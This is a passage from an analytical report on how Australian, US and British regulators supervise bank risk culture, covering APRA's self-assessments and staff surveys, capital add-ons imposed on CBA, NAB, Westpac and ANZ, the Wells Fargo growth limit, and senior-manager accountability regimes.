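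APRA had already warned CBA in December 2015, after a confidential review, that the bank's system for operational risk was not effectively identifying, escalating and addressing significant risks. CBA accepted several specific criticisms but rejected this broader conclusion. Its board began to pay more attention to long-standing problems, but some of those in APRA's review were still unresolved in 2018. The panel reached much the same conclusion as APRA, but with far more evidence and in public, where the bank could not disagree as easily.

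## APRA's self-assessments and risk culture reviews, 2018 to 2026

Since 2015, APRA's risk management standard, CPS 220, has required the board of a bank or insurer to form a view of the institution's risk culture, judge whether it helps the institution stay within its risk appetite, and identify any changes it needs. A parallel standard for superannuation funds, which manage Australians' retirement savings, requires only that the company running the fund instil an appropriate risk culture. CPS 220 was in place two years before APRA opened the inquiry into CBA and already applied to the bank when its auditors issued their third Red report in 2016, so the rule alone was evidently not enough.

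APRA set up a specialist team for governance, culture and remuneration in 2015. The team helped frontline supervisors with particular institutions and led studies of whole industries. In 2018 APRA described its practice and capabilities as "still maturing" in its *Written Submissions of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority*, a reply to a public inquiry into financial misconduct.

At that time APRA had about 200 frontline supervisors for about 600 institutions, so it relied partly on assurances from the institutions and their auditors that controls were working. But in a review of mortgage lending that began in 2014, its supervisors examined banks' practices in much more detail than usual and found that high-level assurances often did not match what the lending departments did.

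### The 36 self-assessments

After the CBA report came out in May 2018, APRA wrote to the chairs of 36 other institutions to ask for self-assessments: nine banks and other deposit-takers, nine general insurers, four life insurers, three health insurers and 11 superannuation companies. Each board had to endorse a written assessment of its institution's governance, accountability and culture against the inquiry's findings. APRA set no format, because it regarded a board's choice of method as a sign of how seriously the board took the task. It expected the work to reach below the top of the organisation, include views from outside the risk department, and tell the board something useful. APRA had received all 36 assessments by mid-December.

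The self-assessments varied in quality, according to APRA's *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* (2019). Some boards copied the CBA inquiry's methods, using case studies, interviews and staff surveys, and many hired consultants to question the results. A small number treated the exercise as paperwork for the regulator and argued that CBA's problems could not occur in a business of their size or kind. A note by the pay consultancy Guerdon Associates, *APRA’s findings on boards’ self-assessment of governance, accountability and culture* (2019), puts the number of boards that were just ticking boxes at six to eight.

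APRA concluded that CBA's weaknesses were not unique, and almost all the institutions admitted to some of them. In most, the risk department had taken over some of the business units' risk work. One institution had split a problem into separate tasks for different leaders. Several years later, it found the problem unresolved and all of those leaders gone. Boards reported that they already knew about most of the weaknesses, but institutions had often waited to work on them until a regulator took an interest or something went wrong.

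The institutions were more candid about their systems than about their leaders. Many said their board challenged executives well and their executive team was strong, yet in the same self-assessment they admitted weaknesses in most or all of the areas the CBA inquiry had covered. They largely denied being complacent, insular or too collegial. APRA suspected that boards and senior managers had a "potential blind spot" about their own effectiveness. The contradiction doesn't prove this, since a good board can inherit bad systems, but a board that has left a known weakness unfixed for years has little basis for calling its oversight effective.

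Boards also had a reason to hold back, because admitting serious problems could lead to a higher capital requirement. They had seen APRA raise CBA's requirement on the day it published the inquiry's report, and in 2019 APRA said it might do the same to institutions whose assessments had identified serious problems. To discourage evasion, APRA also planned to look harder at boards that had not been critical enough of themselves.

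Culture was one of the weakest parts of the assessments. Many institutions based broad conclusions on a few questions added to a general staff survey, and few checked the answers against other evidence. Few could describe their risk culture beyond saying that it lacked CBA's faults. The remedies they proposed were mostly for old computer systems, poor data and missing documents. Only a minority mentioned behaviour such as fear of speaking up or not listening to customers.

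### What the Royal Commission said

While the boards were writing their self-assessments, a Royal Commission, the most formal kind of public inquiry in Australia, was investigating misconduct in banking, superannuation and financial services. In its 2018 interim report, the Commission argued that APRA had contributed to the misconduct by not taking institutions to court, so they had too little to fear. It held that a regulator's persuasion gets its force from enforcement, and that persuading the major institutions had not changed behaviour across the industry. This criticism is a problem for culture supervision, which consists mostly of persuasion.

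The Commission also observed that APRA had been interested in pay largely as a prudential risk. APRA agreed, and accepted that it had treated misconduct as a sign of risk rather than a risk in its own right, unless the misconduct threatened an institution's stability. It had mostly left harm to customers to ASIC. But APRA defended early, private intervention as its core work, and pointed out that it could make demands of an institution or require it to hold more capital without going to court. It conceded that private measures do little to deter others.

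The Commission's final report followed in 2019. In response to its recommendation 5.7, APRA committed to stronger supervision of risk culture. It would review a wide range of institutions chosen according to risk, examine how culture affected non-financial risk, including misconduct, and hold boards directly accountable for fixing problems. APRA also adopted what it called a "constructively tough" approach to enforcement, though it still maintained that it could not "regulate good culture into existence".

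### Ten dimensions and a rule on pay

To compare institutions, APRA needed a common description of what it was looking for. It divides risk culture into ten parts, which APRA's *Risk culture 10 dimensions* defines roughly as follows:

| Dimension | What APRA looks for |
|---|---|
| Leadership | Leaders at every level promote risk management and behave accordingly |
| Decision-making and challenge | People seek out different views, and give and accept criticism |
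| Communication and escalation | Staff discuss risks openly and feel safe raising them |
| Risk capabilities | All three lines have the skills, systems and data they need |
| Alignment with purpose and values | The institution's stated values support good risk management |
| Risk culture assessment and board oversight | The board has a sound way of judging the culture and getting it changed |
| Risk appetite and strategy | Business decisions match the institution's stated risk appetite |
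| Risk governance and controls | Policies, controls and reports support effective oversight |
| Responsibility and accountability | People in all three lines understand and carry out their duties |
| Performance management and incentives | Good risk behaviour brings rewards, and poor behaviour has proportionate consequences |

APRA's idea of culture is wider than DNB's. *Transforming risk culture* (APRA, 2021) separates "risk behaviours" (what people can be seen to do) from "risk architecture" (systems, policies and structures) and counts both as influences on culture. DNB's model contains only behaviour and its causes. APRA's model suits a case like CBA, where important systems had no owner. However, a bank could improve its results under this model by buying better software, without anyone there becoming more willing to object. Like DNB, APRA does not require institutions to adopt its model.

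The dimension on incentives is backed by a binding standard on pay, CPS 511. APRA's pay requirements were previously part of its general governance standard. The 2019 self-assessment paper reported that executives' scorecards gave too much weight to financial results, that risk departments had little say in the scorecards, and that institutions needed better guidelines for cancelling unpaid bonuses and recovering paid ones. APRA announced a separate standard to tie pay more closely to prudent risk management and long-term soundness. Supervisors can check pay more easily than most of the other dimensions. At CBA, for example, counting how many bonuses fell after a poor risk rating was enough to expose the problem.

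### Asking the staff

APRA already surveyed employees when it examined a single institution in depth. In March and April 2021 it surveyed employees across an industry, sending about 40 questions to all of the roughly 11,600 people who worked at ten general insurers. The survey was voluntary and anonymous, and 62% replied. One question tested whether people were reading properly. About 20% of respondents got it wrong, noticeably more than in APRA's earlier surveys of single institutions, and APRA discarded their answers. This left usable answers from about half the workforce (0.62 × 0.80 = 0.50).

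For each dimension, APRA calculated the share of answers that agreed with its statements and ranked the insurers. Agreement was lowest on controls, challenge and accountability. Two insurers were mostly in the top quarter, and four others had most of the bottom results. A board can use such a ranking to see how its insurer compares with its peers, but some insurer will always be at the bottom, even if none has serious problems. APRA warned that even the top insurers had room to improve.

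The main survey, in late 2021, went to about 165,500 employees of 18 banks and other deposit-takers, including the five largest. The response rate was 42% at the five largest and 59% at the rest, and far fewer people failed the reading test (6% and 7%). APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture*, published in November 2022, reports these main results:

- **Resources.** Three-quarters of executives thought their bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management. Legal, risk and compliance staff were far less positive. On average, a third of all respondents could not agree that they had the budget, systems and skills to improve it.
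- **Speaking up.** Executives and ordinary staff felt about equally encouraged to report risks promptly. But there was an 8% difference between them on whether it was safe to speak up and whether people admitted mistakes.
- **Responsibilities.** Executives' agreement that people understood the roles of the three lines differed by 42% between the highest and lowest bank.
- **Challenge.** Executives believed that leaders challenged decisions properly and encouraged others to do so. Staff with nobody reporting to them were less convinced.

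The first result is probably the most useful to a supervisor, because questions about money are more likely than questions about fear to identify a bank like CBA, where problems were reported but left unresolved.

APRA's interpretation of risk staff's answers deserves some caution. At the insurers, legal, compliance and risk employees were among the most positive of any department, and APRA thought this was likely because risk management was their job. At the banks, they were less positive than the executives, which APRA attributed to their close knowledge of what needed improving. Both explanations are plausible, and the comparisons are not quite the same, since one was with other departments and the other with senior managers. But if positive and negative answers can both be explained this easily, neither is strong evidence about an institution until someone asks people why they answered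 as they did.

Better support for the survey comes from its agreement with other evidence. At most of the banks, the areas where staff were least positive were often ones that supervisors had already marked for improvement. APRA calls this a clear correlation but gives no figure. The overlap also means that supervisors already knew much of what the survey found, although a board may find it harder to dismiss the views of thousands of its own employees than a letter from a regulator.

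Another 33 insurers and superannuation funds then took part in the survey. By November 2022 it had gone to more than 230,000 employees of 61 institutions, according to a speech by Stuart Bingham, who ran APRA's governance, culture, remuneration and accountability unit (Libatique, 2022, *APRA boss on improving the risk culture in financial services*).

### On-site reviews, and what each method misses

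In 2018 APRA also planned on-site reviews of risk culture to deal with weaknesses before they caused harm. It calls its detailed examinations of individual institutions "deep dives". Little is public about their findings, so they are harder to judge than the survey.

APRA can also make an institution pay for an independent review. It did this with ANZ, one of the country's largest banks, over employee conduct and the management of non-financial risk in the bank's Global Markets business. The review had to examine the root causes, whether they extended to the rest of the bank, and whether ANZ's existing repair programme would be enough. FST Media's *ANZ accepts CEU with APRA finding root causes of risk failings unresolved* reports that the reviewers noted some improvement in culture and conduct but also identified root causes behind the failings. ANZ was among the 36 institutions that had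 assessed themselves in 2018. That exercise may have been unrelated to the trading business, but completing it clearly did not guarantee that a bank had dealt with the causes of its problems.

The self-assessments required few resources from APRA and drew on knowledge that no outsider had, but they were least reliable about the boards that signed them. Staff surveys avoid this problem because management does not write the answers, and no other APRA method can reach every employee. But most employees never see the board at work, and they judge their bank by what they are used to, so staff at a complacent bank may sincerely agree that its controls are good. At the largest banks, more than half the staff did not reply, and they may have been the most frightened employees or the busiest.

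An on-site review can find out why people answered as they did, and it can study the board itself, but such reviews are hard to carry out across many institutions. DNB needed up to about one specialist-year for each inspection. At that rate, inspecting all of APRA's 600 or so institutions once every five years would take about 120 specialists, more than half the number of frontline supervisors APRA had in 2018. It therefore makes sense for APRA to use less labour-intensive methods to choose where to look. It could sensibly start with a bank whose board praises its own openness but whose junior staff disagree. It should not treat the results of those methods as conclusive, and APRA itself says that survey results alone are not enough to determine an institution's risk culture.

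### From surveys to board rules, 2023 to 2026

APRA meant the survey to track change over time. In November 2022 it saw value in repeating the survey but had not decided when. It does not appear to have published a second round since, so the results cover only 2021 and 2022. It is also unclear whether the specialist unit still exists in the form it had under Bingham.

In APRA's 2023 survey of the companies it supervises, 88% of respondents said the regulator had a positive impact on their risk culture, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *APRA Releases Latest Stakeholder Survey Results*. The figure measures their opinion of APRA rather than any change in behaviour.

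APRA's main project since then has been rewriting its governance standards. Gilbert + Tobin's *APRA’s governance overhaul*, a law firm's note, calls this the first material overhaul since 2012 and says that poor practices had persisted in areas such as directors' skills, board performance reviews and conflicts of interest. APRA published a discussion paper in March 2025 and a full draft on 16 June 2026. The draft combines five standards into one, under the existing name CPS 510. APRA planned to issue the final version in late 2026 and apply it from early 2028.

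The draft would let boards delegate more of their compliance work to committees and managers, because directors had complained that it took up too much of their time. But boards could not delegate their oversight of culture, including risk culture, according to *APRA's governance reset*, a note by another law firm, Clayton Utz. The draft would also set minimum requirements for the quality and timeliness of the information that managers give the board, which many institutions had reported as a weakness in their 2018 self-assessments.

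The proposal that most directly addresses the blind spot of 2019 concerns board reviews. Boards would still assess their own performance every year, but larger institutions would also need an outside expert to do it every three years, and would have to show progress on the recommendations they accepted. APRA's *Governance Review Consultation Paper* (2026) promises guidance on keeping these reviewers independent. That guidance will be important because a reviewer who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A board could also avoid having to show progress on awkward recommendations by not accepting them.

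The most disputed proposal is a default 12-year limit on how long non-executive directors can serve. APRA had first suggested ten years. AustralianSuper, a large superannuation fund, saw no justification for fixed time limits, and the Australian Council of Trade Unions called the proposal regulatory overreach. Jeremy Cooper, who once led a government review of the superannuation system, supports the limit and would have preferred nine years. In *Super funds must adhere to governance standards they demand of others*, Cooper (2026) notes that large funds vote against long-serving directors at the companies they invest in. He also quotes APRA, which said it turned to a fixed rule because a decade of experience had shown supervision and guidance alone to be "ineffective in changing practices".

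## Capital add-ons, undertakings and growth limits as sanctions, 2018 to 2026

When guidance fails, a supervisor can penalise a bank for a weak risk culture. APRA does this mainly with capital add-ons, and it announces the amount and the reason for each bank. In serious cases, APRA also accepts an enforceable undertaking, a written promise that a court can enforce. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, imposed a harsher sanction on Wells Fargo by stopping the bank from growing.

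### What the add-on cost the Commonwealth Bank

In 2018 APRA required CBA to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital against operational risk, the risk of loss from failures of people, processes or systems. This was not a fine, and CBA kept the money. Banking rules convert such a requirement into risk-weighted assets. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, each dollar of required capital corresponds to 1/0.08 = 12.5 dollars of risk-weighted assets, so the requirement added A$12.5 billion to CBA's risk-weighted assets.

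CBA (2018) published the effect on its main capital ratio, which counts only Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. At the end of 2017 the bank had A$45.9 billion of this capital:

- Without the add-on: 45.9 / 440.8 = 10.4%
- With the add-on: 45.9 / 453.3 = 10.1%

The difference before rounding is 29 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. By the end of March 2018, CBA's capital ratio had slipped for other reasons. On the March figures, the add-on lowered it by 27 basis points to 9.8%, according to *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on*, an article on Risk.net. APRA had set a benchmark of 10.5% for January 2020, so the add-on widened a gap that CBA already had to close.

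CBA needed about A$1.3 billion of CET1 to hold 10.5% against another A$12.5 billion of risk-weighted assets. If shareholders expect to earn 10% a year on that capital, and it replaces borrowing that would have cost the bank 3% after tax, the net cost to them is 7%, or roughly A$90 million a year. That is about 1% of CBA's profit the year before, which was nearly A$10 billion. Even if the bank saved nothing on borrowing, the cost would be only about A$130 million a year.

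### What the bank promised

CBA gave its undertaking on 30 April 2018, the day before APRA published the inquiry's report. The bank had to agree a remedial plan with APRA within 60 days. The report made 35 recommendations by the bank's count, and for each one the plan had to include a measurable response, a timetable and the name of an accountable executive. APRA endorsed the plan on 29 June.

CBA also had to appoint an independent reviewer, subject to APRA's approval, who would report to APRA every three months. It chose Promontory, a consultancy owned by IBM. Promontory's *Independent Review of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia’s Remedial Action Plan* (2018) was the first of 13 reports. The reviewer checked whether CBA was complying with the undertaking and whether the items the bank thought were complete, or nearly complete, were really done.

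The terms on pay addressed the bank's past reluctance to cut bonuses for poor risk management. By 30 June 2018, CBA had to tell APRA how the inquiry's findings had affected the pay of current and past executives. It also had to give significant weight to completing the plan in senior executives' performance scorecards, so a delay could reduce their bonuses as well as keep the add-on in place.

APRA set no end date for the add-on. CBA could apply to have all or part of it removed once it believed it could prove, to APRA's satisfaction, that it had kept its promises. The add-on therefore gave CBA a continuing reason to meet the deadlines in the plan.

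### Release in two steps

On 20 November 2020 APRA halved the add-on to A$500 million (APRA, 2020). Promontory had reported significant progress, and APRA had done its own checks on risk management, compliance, pay and risk culture. APRA thought substantial work was still needed before the improvements would be firmly established across the bank. The reduction raised CBA's capital ratio by 17 basis points, according to CBA (2020).

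The plan closed in September 2021, when Promontory's last quarterly report confirmed that CBA had carried out every recommendation. Banking Day's *CBA completes remedial action plan* quotes Promontory's view that this was only the "short game". CBA then had to show over a further transition period that the changes would last. On 30 September 2022, APRA (2022) removed the remaining A$500 million add-on, once it was satisfied that the improvements were sustainable. Releasing the add-on in two parts was sensible, because it rewarded progress and still gave CBA a reason to keep up the effort.

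On the assumptions above, the add-on cost CBA's shareholders about A$320 million over its whole life of nearly four and a half years.

The arrangement depended heavily on the reviewer, whom the bank had hired and might hire again. CBA rehired Promontory in 2024 and 2025 to check whether the results had lasted, and ANZ also chose Promontory as its reviewer. Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026) concluded that CBA's results had lasted, based on information from the bank, several weeks of meetings and observation of some of its risk committees. It also warned that continued financial success could make the bank less attentive again. This doesn't show that Promontory was lenient, but it makes APRA's separate checks before each release more important.

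### The other Australian add-ons

In July 2019 APRA (2019) raised the capital requirements of the other three major banks by A$500 million each, after reading their self-assessments. It described all three as financially sound, but said their cultures had been too accepting of long-standing gaps. The add-ons were to stay in place until the banks completed their repair programmes and closed those gaps.

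| Bank | Add-on | Main reason | Reduction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | A$1 billion, May 2018 | Findings of the inquiry | Halved November 2020; removed September 2022 |
| National Australia Bank (NAB) | A$500 million, July 2019 | Weaknesses in its self-assessment | Removed 2024 |
| Westpac | A$500 million, July 2019; another A$500 million, December 2019 | Weaknesses in its self-assessment; then concerns about risk governance | Halved July 2024; removed October 2025 |
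| ANZ | A$500 million, July 2019; raised to A$750 million in 2024 and A$1 billion in April 2025 | Weaknesses in its self-assessment; then their persistence and problems in Global Markets | Stays until ANZ completes its repairs to APRA's satisfaction |

NAB's case was the simplest. APRA (2024) removed the bank's capital add-on once NAB had finished its programme and fixed the problems identified in its self-assessment. Westpac and ANZ took longer, and both gave court enforceable undertakings.

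#### Westpac

In November 2019 AUSTRAC sued Westpac over its money-laundering controls, as it had sued CBA two years earlier. The following month APRA opened a review of Westpac's risk governance and doubled the bank's capital add-on. Westpac later admitted to breaking the law more than 23 million times and agreed to a A$1.3 billion penalty, according to APRA's *Court Enforceable Undertaking* (2020).

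A year after APRA doubled the add-on, its deputy chair, John Lonsdale, said Westpac's progress was "not good enough" (InvestorDaily, *Westpac hit with new regulatory action*). New problems were still appearing while old ones persisted. Westpac's December 2020 undertaking therefore required it to combine its main repair programmes into one plan within 90 days, with a timetable and named people responsible for delivery. The bank also appointed an independent reviewer. APRA (2025) declared the work complete on 15 October 2025, more than six years after the first add-on.

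On the assumptions used for CBA, those add-ons cost Westpac's shareholders about A$500 million in total, well under half the money-laundering penalty. Unlike the penalty, which was for past breaches, the add-ons could rise or fall with the bank's later behaviour.

APRA also used liquidity rules against Westpac, partly because of its risk culture. Banks must hold enough liquid assets (cash and assets they can sell easily) to cover the net cash outflow expected in a month of stress. From 2020 until September 2022, APRA made Westpac add 10% to its estimate of that outflow. For a bank with A$130 of liquid assets for every A$100 of net outflow, this would cut the ratio from 130% to about 118% (130/110). This kind of sanction forces a bank to hold more liquid assets rather than more shareholders' money.

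#### ANZ

ANZ's first add-on reduced its capital ratio by 18 basis points, according to ANZ's *APRA to apply additional operational risk capital requirement* (2019). The add-on was to apply until the bank completed the improvements in its own "roadmap". Five years later, APRA was still finding the same kinds of weakness, and serious concerns had emerged about conduct in the Global Markets business.

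The consultancy Oliver Wyman carried out the independent review that APRA then required. Over five months, it read more than 1,400 documents, surveyed 3,400 employees and held over 110 interviews. ANZ (2025) emphasised the favourable findings, including that staff were broadly willing to speak up and that misconduct was not widespread. APRA (2025) emphasised the reviewers' warning that shortcomings in Global Markets might also exist elsewhere in the bank. In April 2025, APRA raised the add-on to A$1 billion and accepted an undertaking from ANZ.

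ANZ's undertaking first required an independent reviewer to identify the root causes and "behavioural drivers" of weaknesses across the bank, and to compare them with the fixes ANZ had already planned. ANZ then had to write a new plan, which APRA approved on 7 November 2025. When ANZ believes it has finished, a senior executive or the chair of a board committee must confirm in writing that the bank has substantially achieved the intended results. Like CBA, ANZ must link executives' pay to delivery of the plan.

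The following month APRA amended the terms on the reviewer's reports. APRA's *Court Enforceable Undertaking Varied* (2025) requires one report on how ANZ has set up the plan, and others on its progress and whether it is achieving the intended results. In its first report, in 2026, Promontory found that the pace of change at the bank was putting pressure on its risk work and often reflected "competing priorities", according to The Business Times' *ANZ Bank’s profit tops estimates on CEO turnaround strategy*. The new chief executive was cutting costs and reorganising the bank at the same time.

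#### Add-ons for faulty reporting

APRA also uses add-ons when its main finding is about wrong figures rather than culture. In September 2026 it imposed a A$50 million capital add-on and licence conditions on ING's Australian bank after finding that the bank had overstated its liquidity for years (Martin 2026, *APRA slaps ING with capital add-on over liquidity failures*). In November it added A$100 million to Macquarie's existing A$500 million add-on because the group had understated the capital for its non-bank business since 2019 (Martin 2026, *Macquarie faces $100m overlay after capital miscalculation breach*). Wrong figures may have cultural causes, but a supervisor can justify the extra capital without proving them.

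### The limit on Wells Fargo

In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The Fed blamed weak oversight by the board and poor risk management. It gave the bank 60 days to submit plans for improving both, and required an independent review of the results before it would lift the limit. The Fed lifted the limit on 3 June 2025.

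A growth limit becomes more expensive every year that competitors expand. A bank with $1.95 trillion of assets that grew 4% a year would reach about $2.6 trillion after seven years and four months. If it earned 1% a year on its assets, the extra $650 billion would bring in about $6.5 billion in the last year alone. Shareholders of a bank under a growth limit would not lose all of that, because the bank could return to them the capital that growth would have needed. The 4% assumption may be too low for a large American bank in those years, since JPMorgan Chase, which was free to expand, grew from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion.

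A growth limit can also hurt customers, because a bank at its maximum size has to refuse deposits or loans. In April 2020 the Fed exempted loans made under emergency small-business programmes from Wells Fargo's limit so that the bank could lend more through them. A capital add-on, by contrast, lets a bank grow if its shareholders provide the money.

Wells Fargo faced the heavier sanction and took longer to be released. It spent more than seven years under its growth limit, compared with nearly four and a half for CBA under its capital add-on and just over six for Westpac. These periods show that a board can take years to satisfy its supervisor even when delay costs billions. They are not a fair test of which sanction works better, because the banks had different problems and the regulators had different standards.

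### Whether the price matters to a bank

WSWS (2018), a socialist news site, called CBA's add-on an "insignificant" part of the bank's A$64 billion of capital and the undertaking "worthless". The site wanted the bank punished for its treatment of customers, and it was largely right about the add-on's size. ANZ's add-on was also small. The bank put the A$250 million increase in 2025 at five basis points of its capital ratio and expected the additional work to have no material effect on its costs. Its profit for the year to September 2026 then rose by 31% to A$7.59 billion, according to iTnews' *ANZ stands up an 'enterprise AI control plane'*. At the rate estimated for CBA, an add-on of A$1 billion would cost about 1.2% of that profit.

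Yet boards want to be rid of add-ons. ANZ's chairman, Paul O'Sullivan, said the bank was disappointed to have fallen short of APRA's expectations and wanted the capital released as quickly as possible. The pressure probably comes partly from publicity, since investors can see every year that the regulator does not trust the bank's management. An add-on also helps a risk department argue for funding. At CBA, where managers had to compete for money, they could now point to the capital that the bank would get back if it finished fixing its problems.

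ANZ's record is the best evidence against relying on capital add-ons alone. The bank had an add-on from 2019 and a programme to earn its release, but APRA concluded in 2025 that completing the programme would not fix the wider weaknesses. By linking release to the completion of planned work, APRA had given ANZ a reason to complete tasks whether or not they changed how people handled risk. The 2025 undertaking is meant to correct this by starting with the causes and checking results. Whether those results have been "substantially achieved" is still a matter of judgement, and a bank that wants its capital back will interpret the phrase generously.

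The measurable steps in CBA's plan have the same drawback. Promontory acknowledged this when it wrote that people would judge CBA's reforms by what customers experienced, rather than by the quality of revised processes and documents. But a demand to improve the culture with no agreed steps would leave a bank unsure what to do and APRA with little to enforce.

APRA's add-ons also combine two purposes that can conflict, covering possible losses and penalising the bank. Officially, a bank with poor controls must have more capital because its risk of loss is higher. But APRA gave three different banks the same round figure on the same day, when one would expect amounts based only on risk to follow from an estimate of each bank's likely losses. It also made release of the add-ons depend on promised repairs, as it might with a penalty, and the Risk.net article on CBA called that bank's add-on a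 penalty.

The combination lets APRA act on weaknesses that have not yet led to a breach of the law or a loss. Lonsdale said of ANZ that APRA was not prepared to wait for a serious problem before it acted. A fine, by contrast, usually requires a proven breach, and the bank does not get the money back if it improves.

But without a published method for setting the size of an add-on, a bank cannot easily tell whether the amount reflects its current risk, its past misconduct or its slow progress in fixing problems. The cost also falls on shareholders, who did not run the bank, and barely affects the executives who did unless the board cuts their pay. That is why the undertakings of both CBA and ANZ contain terms on executives' pay.

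## Making named executives answerable, 2016 to 2026

CBA and ANZ accepted terms on their executives' pay only once they were in trouble. An accountability regime puts similar pressure on senior executives at every bank from the day they start, by specifying what each one is responsible for. Britain began applying its Senior Managers and Certification Regime to banks in March 2016 and extended it fully to insurers in December 2018.

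The idea came from the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which found in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided responsibility for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", according to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

### How the British regime works

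Two regulators run the regime. The PRA supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. One or both must approve candidates before they take senior management roles. These roles include chief executive, finance chief and head of operations, as well as some non-executive roles, such as chair of the board or of its audit, risk or pay committee. The bank must first satisfy itself that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound.

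Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Some duties come with the post, so the finance chief always answers for the bank's financial resources. The bank must divide others, including whistleblowing and the adoption of the firm's culture, among its senior managers. It then combines all this in a responsibilities map showing who manages what and who reports to whom. Drawing up the map should expose gaps like the one at CBA, where an important record of loan collateral had no owner for years.

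Senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control and within the rules. They may delegate work but must take reasonable steps in doing so. They must also tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. The PRA judges whether a manager's steps were reasonable in light of the firm's size and complexity. A manager who falls short can face a fine or a ban from the industry.

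Pay rules that predate the regime add to the pressure on senior staff. Banks must hold back part of their senior people's bonuses for several years and pay much of it in shares or similar instruments. If something goes wrong in the meantime, the bank can cancel the unpaid part and sometimes recover what it has already paid.

Each year, the bank itself must certify that staff below senior-manager level who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone. A bank that hires a senior manager or certified employee must get references covering the previous six years, so that people with poor records can't simply move to another bank.

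### Australia and Ireland

Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime began in July 2018 with the largest banks, two months after APRA published the CBA report. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in March 2024 and has covered insurers and superannuation funds since March 2025. APRA and ASIC run it jointly.

The Australian regime also uses accountability statements, maps, a duty to take reasonable steps and deferred bonuses. But an Australian institution judges its executives' suitability itself and then registers them with the regulators, whereas a British institution has had to wait for approval. The main sanctions for an Australian executive are disqualification and the loss of deferred pay. In 2020 the PRA listed Ireland among the countries planning a similar regime, and Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime has since taken effect.

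### When a compliance system fails

Suppose a British bank must report large cash deposits to the authorities. A software update stops some of the reports, and nobody notices for 18 months. The bank's map might divide the responsibility like this:

| Manager | Area of responsibility | Evidence of reasonable steps |
|---|---|---|
| Head of operations | The bank's technology | Tests before the update, and a prompt response to error messages |
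| Head of financial crime compliance | Meeting the reporting law | Regular checks on the number of reports, and a written query when it fell |
| Chair of the audit committee | Oversight of internal audit | Minutes of the committee following up audit findings |

To penalise a manager for the bank's breach, the regulator must prove that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in that position. The map largely settles who was responsible. At CBA, by contrast, a management committee was still trying to establish in late 2016 who had been responsible for a failure of this kind.

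Managers don't formally have to prove anything, but a manager without records will struggle to answer the regulator's case. The case against a head of operations would be much stronger if the head of compliance had asked twice why the number of reports had fallen, and the head of operations had replied that all was well without checking.

The PRA brought a case of this type against Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. According to the Bank of England, of which the PRA is part, Abarca had been responsible for complying with the rules on outsourcing and for TSB's main outsourcing relationship. The PRA therefore had to decide whether he had done enough. Eight weeks before the move, TSB had still not ensured that its contractor, SABIS, had a fully developed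 system for managing its own suppliers, according to a passage of the PRA's decision quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, says the PRA also criticised the assurance he had given TSB's board.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) set Abarca's fine at £116,600, reduced by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal had to decide how much a reasonable manager would have done.

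The duty is harder to apply when software makes decisions by itself. No response to the Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance, argued for changing the accountability model, according to *SMCR+ View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. But the review identified a difficulty when an AI system acts within set limits and people only monitor it. Although it may be clear which manager is accountable, that manager will find it hard to show meaningful control over the system, and therefore to show that they took reasonable steps.

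### Who must act, and why nobody did

DNB designs its interviews and observations to find out why the head of compliance in the example accepted a poor answer. Perhaps the head of operations was close to the chief executive. A responsibilities map would not show such a reason. But a culture inspection often ends with a finding about a whole board, and each director can leave the remedy to the others. Under an accountability regime, the supervisor can ask the bank to name one person who will fix the problem.

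The PRA already does this with other risks. In its letters after important meetings, it increasingly asks the bank to identify a senior manager who will deal with the risks supervisors have found. In 2018 the PRA's head, Sam Woods, said supervisors would ask which manager was "on the hook" for each priority and how success or failure would affect that manager's pay. In an internal survey in 2019, about 70% of PRA supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

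Responsibility for culture is harder to assign than responsibility for a computer system. A manager can test software before it goes live but has no equivalent test of whether staff will report mistakes. The manager responsible for culture may therefore rely on training records and survey results as evidence of having taken reasonable steps.

### Whether fear of blame makes people less open

Critics of individual accountability argue that people who fear for their careers avoid sensible risks, write everything down for their own protection and keep doubts to themselves. This would be a serious problem for culture supervision, which needs directors to talk frankly about what went wrong.

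Some evidence supports the objection. Half of the firms in the PRA's 2020 survey said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse, and some attributed this partly to uncertainty about what they had to document. The PRA also found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment on a reference. It thought some firms might be using references more punitively than necessary, since people can learn from their mistakes.

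The law requires managers to take reasonable steps, so a manager who made a sensible decision that turned out badly should be safe. Senior managers also have a duty to disclose problems, which makes concealment dangerous. Greater caution may be welcome in an industry whose excessive risk-taking led to the 2008 crisis. In the survey, 93% of firms thought people were making decisions at the right level of seniority.

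This is persuasive for known problems, where early disclosure is usually the safest course. It is less persuasive for the half-formed doubts and criticisms of colleagues that DNB's inspectors try to draw out, which nobody has a clear duty to report. Bankers in the Netherlands already suspected that their answers could affect their suitability tests. A regulator that uses both methods would have to decide what its inspectors may pass on to its enforcement lawyers, and tell the bank before the first interview.

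### What firms told the regulator

The most favourable evidence comes from the same survey. In early 2020 the PRA invited 140 banks and insurers to take part, and 120 replied. The PRA sent one set of questions to the senior manager overseeing the regime at each firm and another to the department that ran it. Of the senior managers, 94% thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 83% saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of close colleagues.

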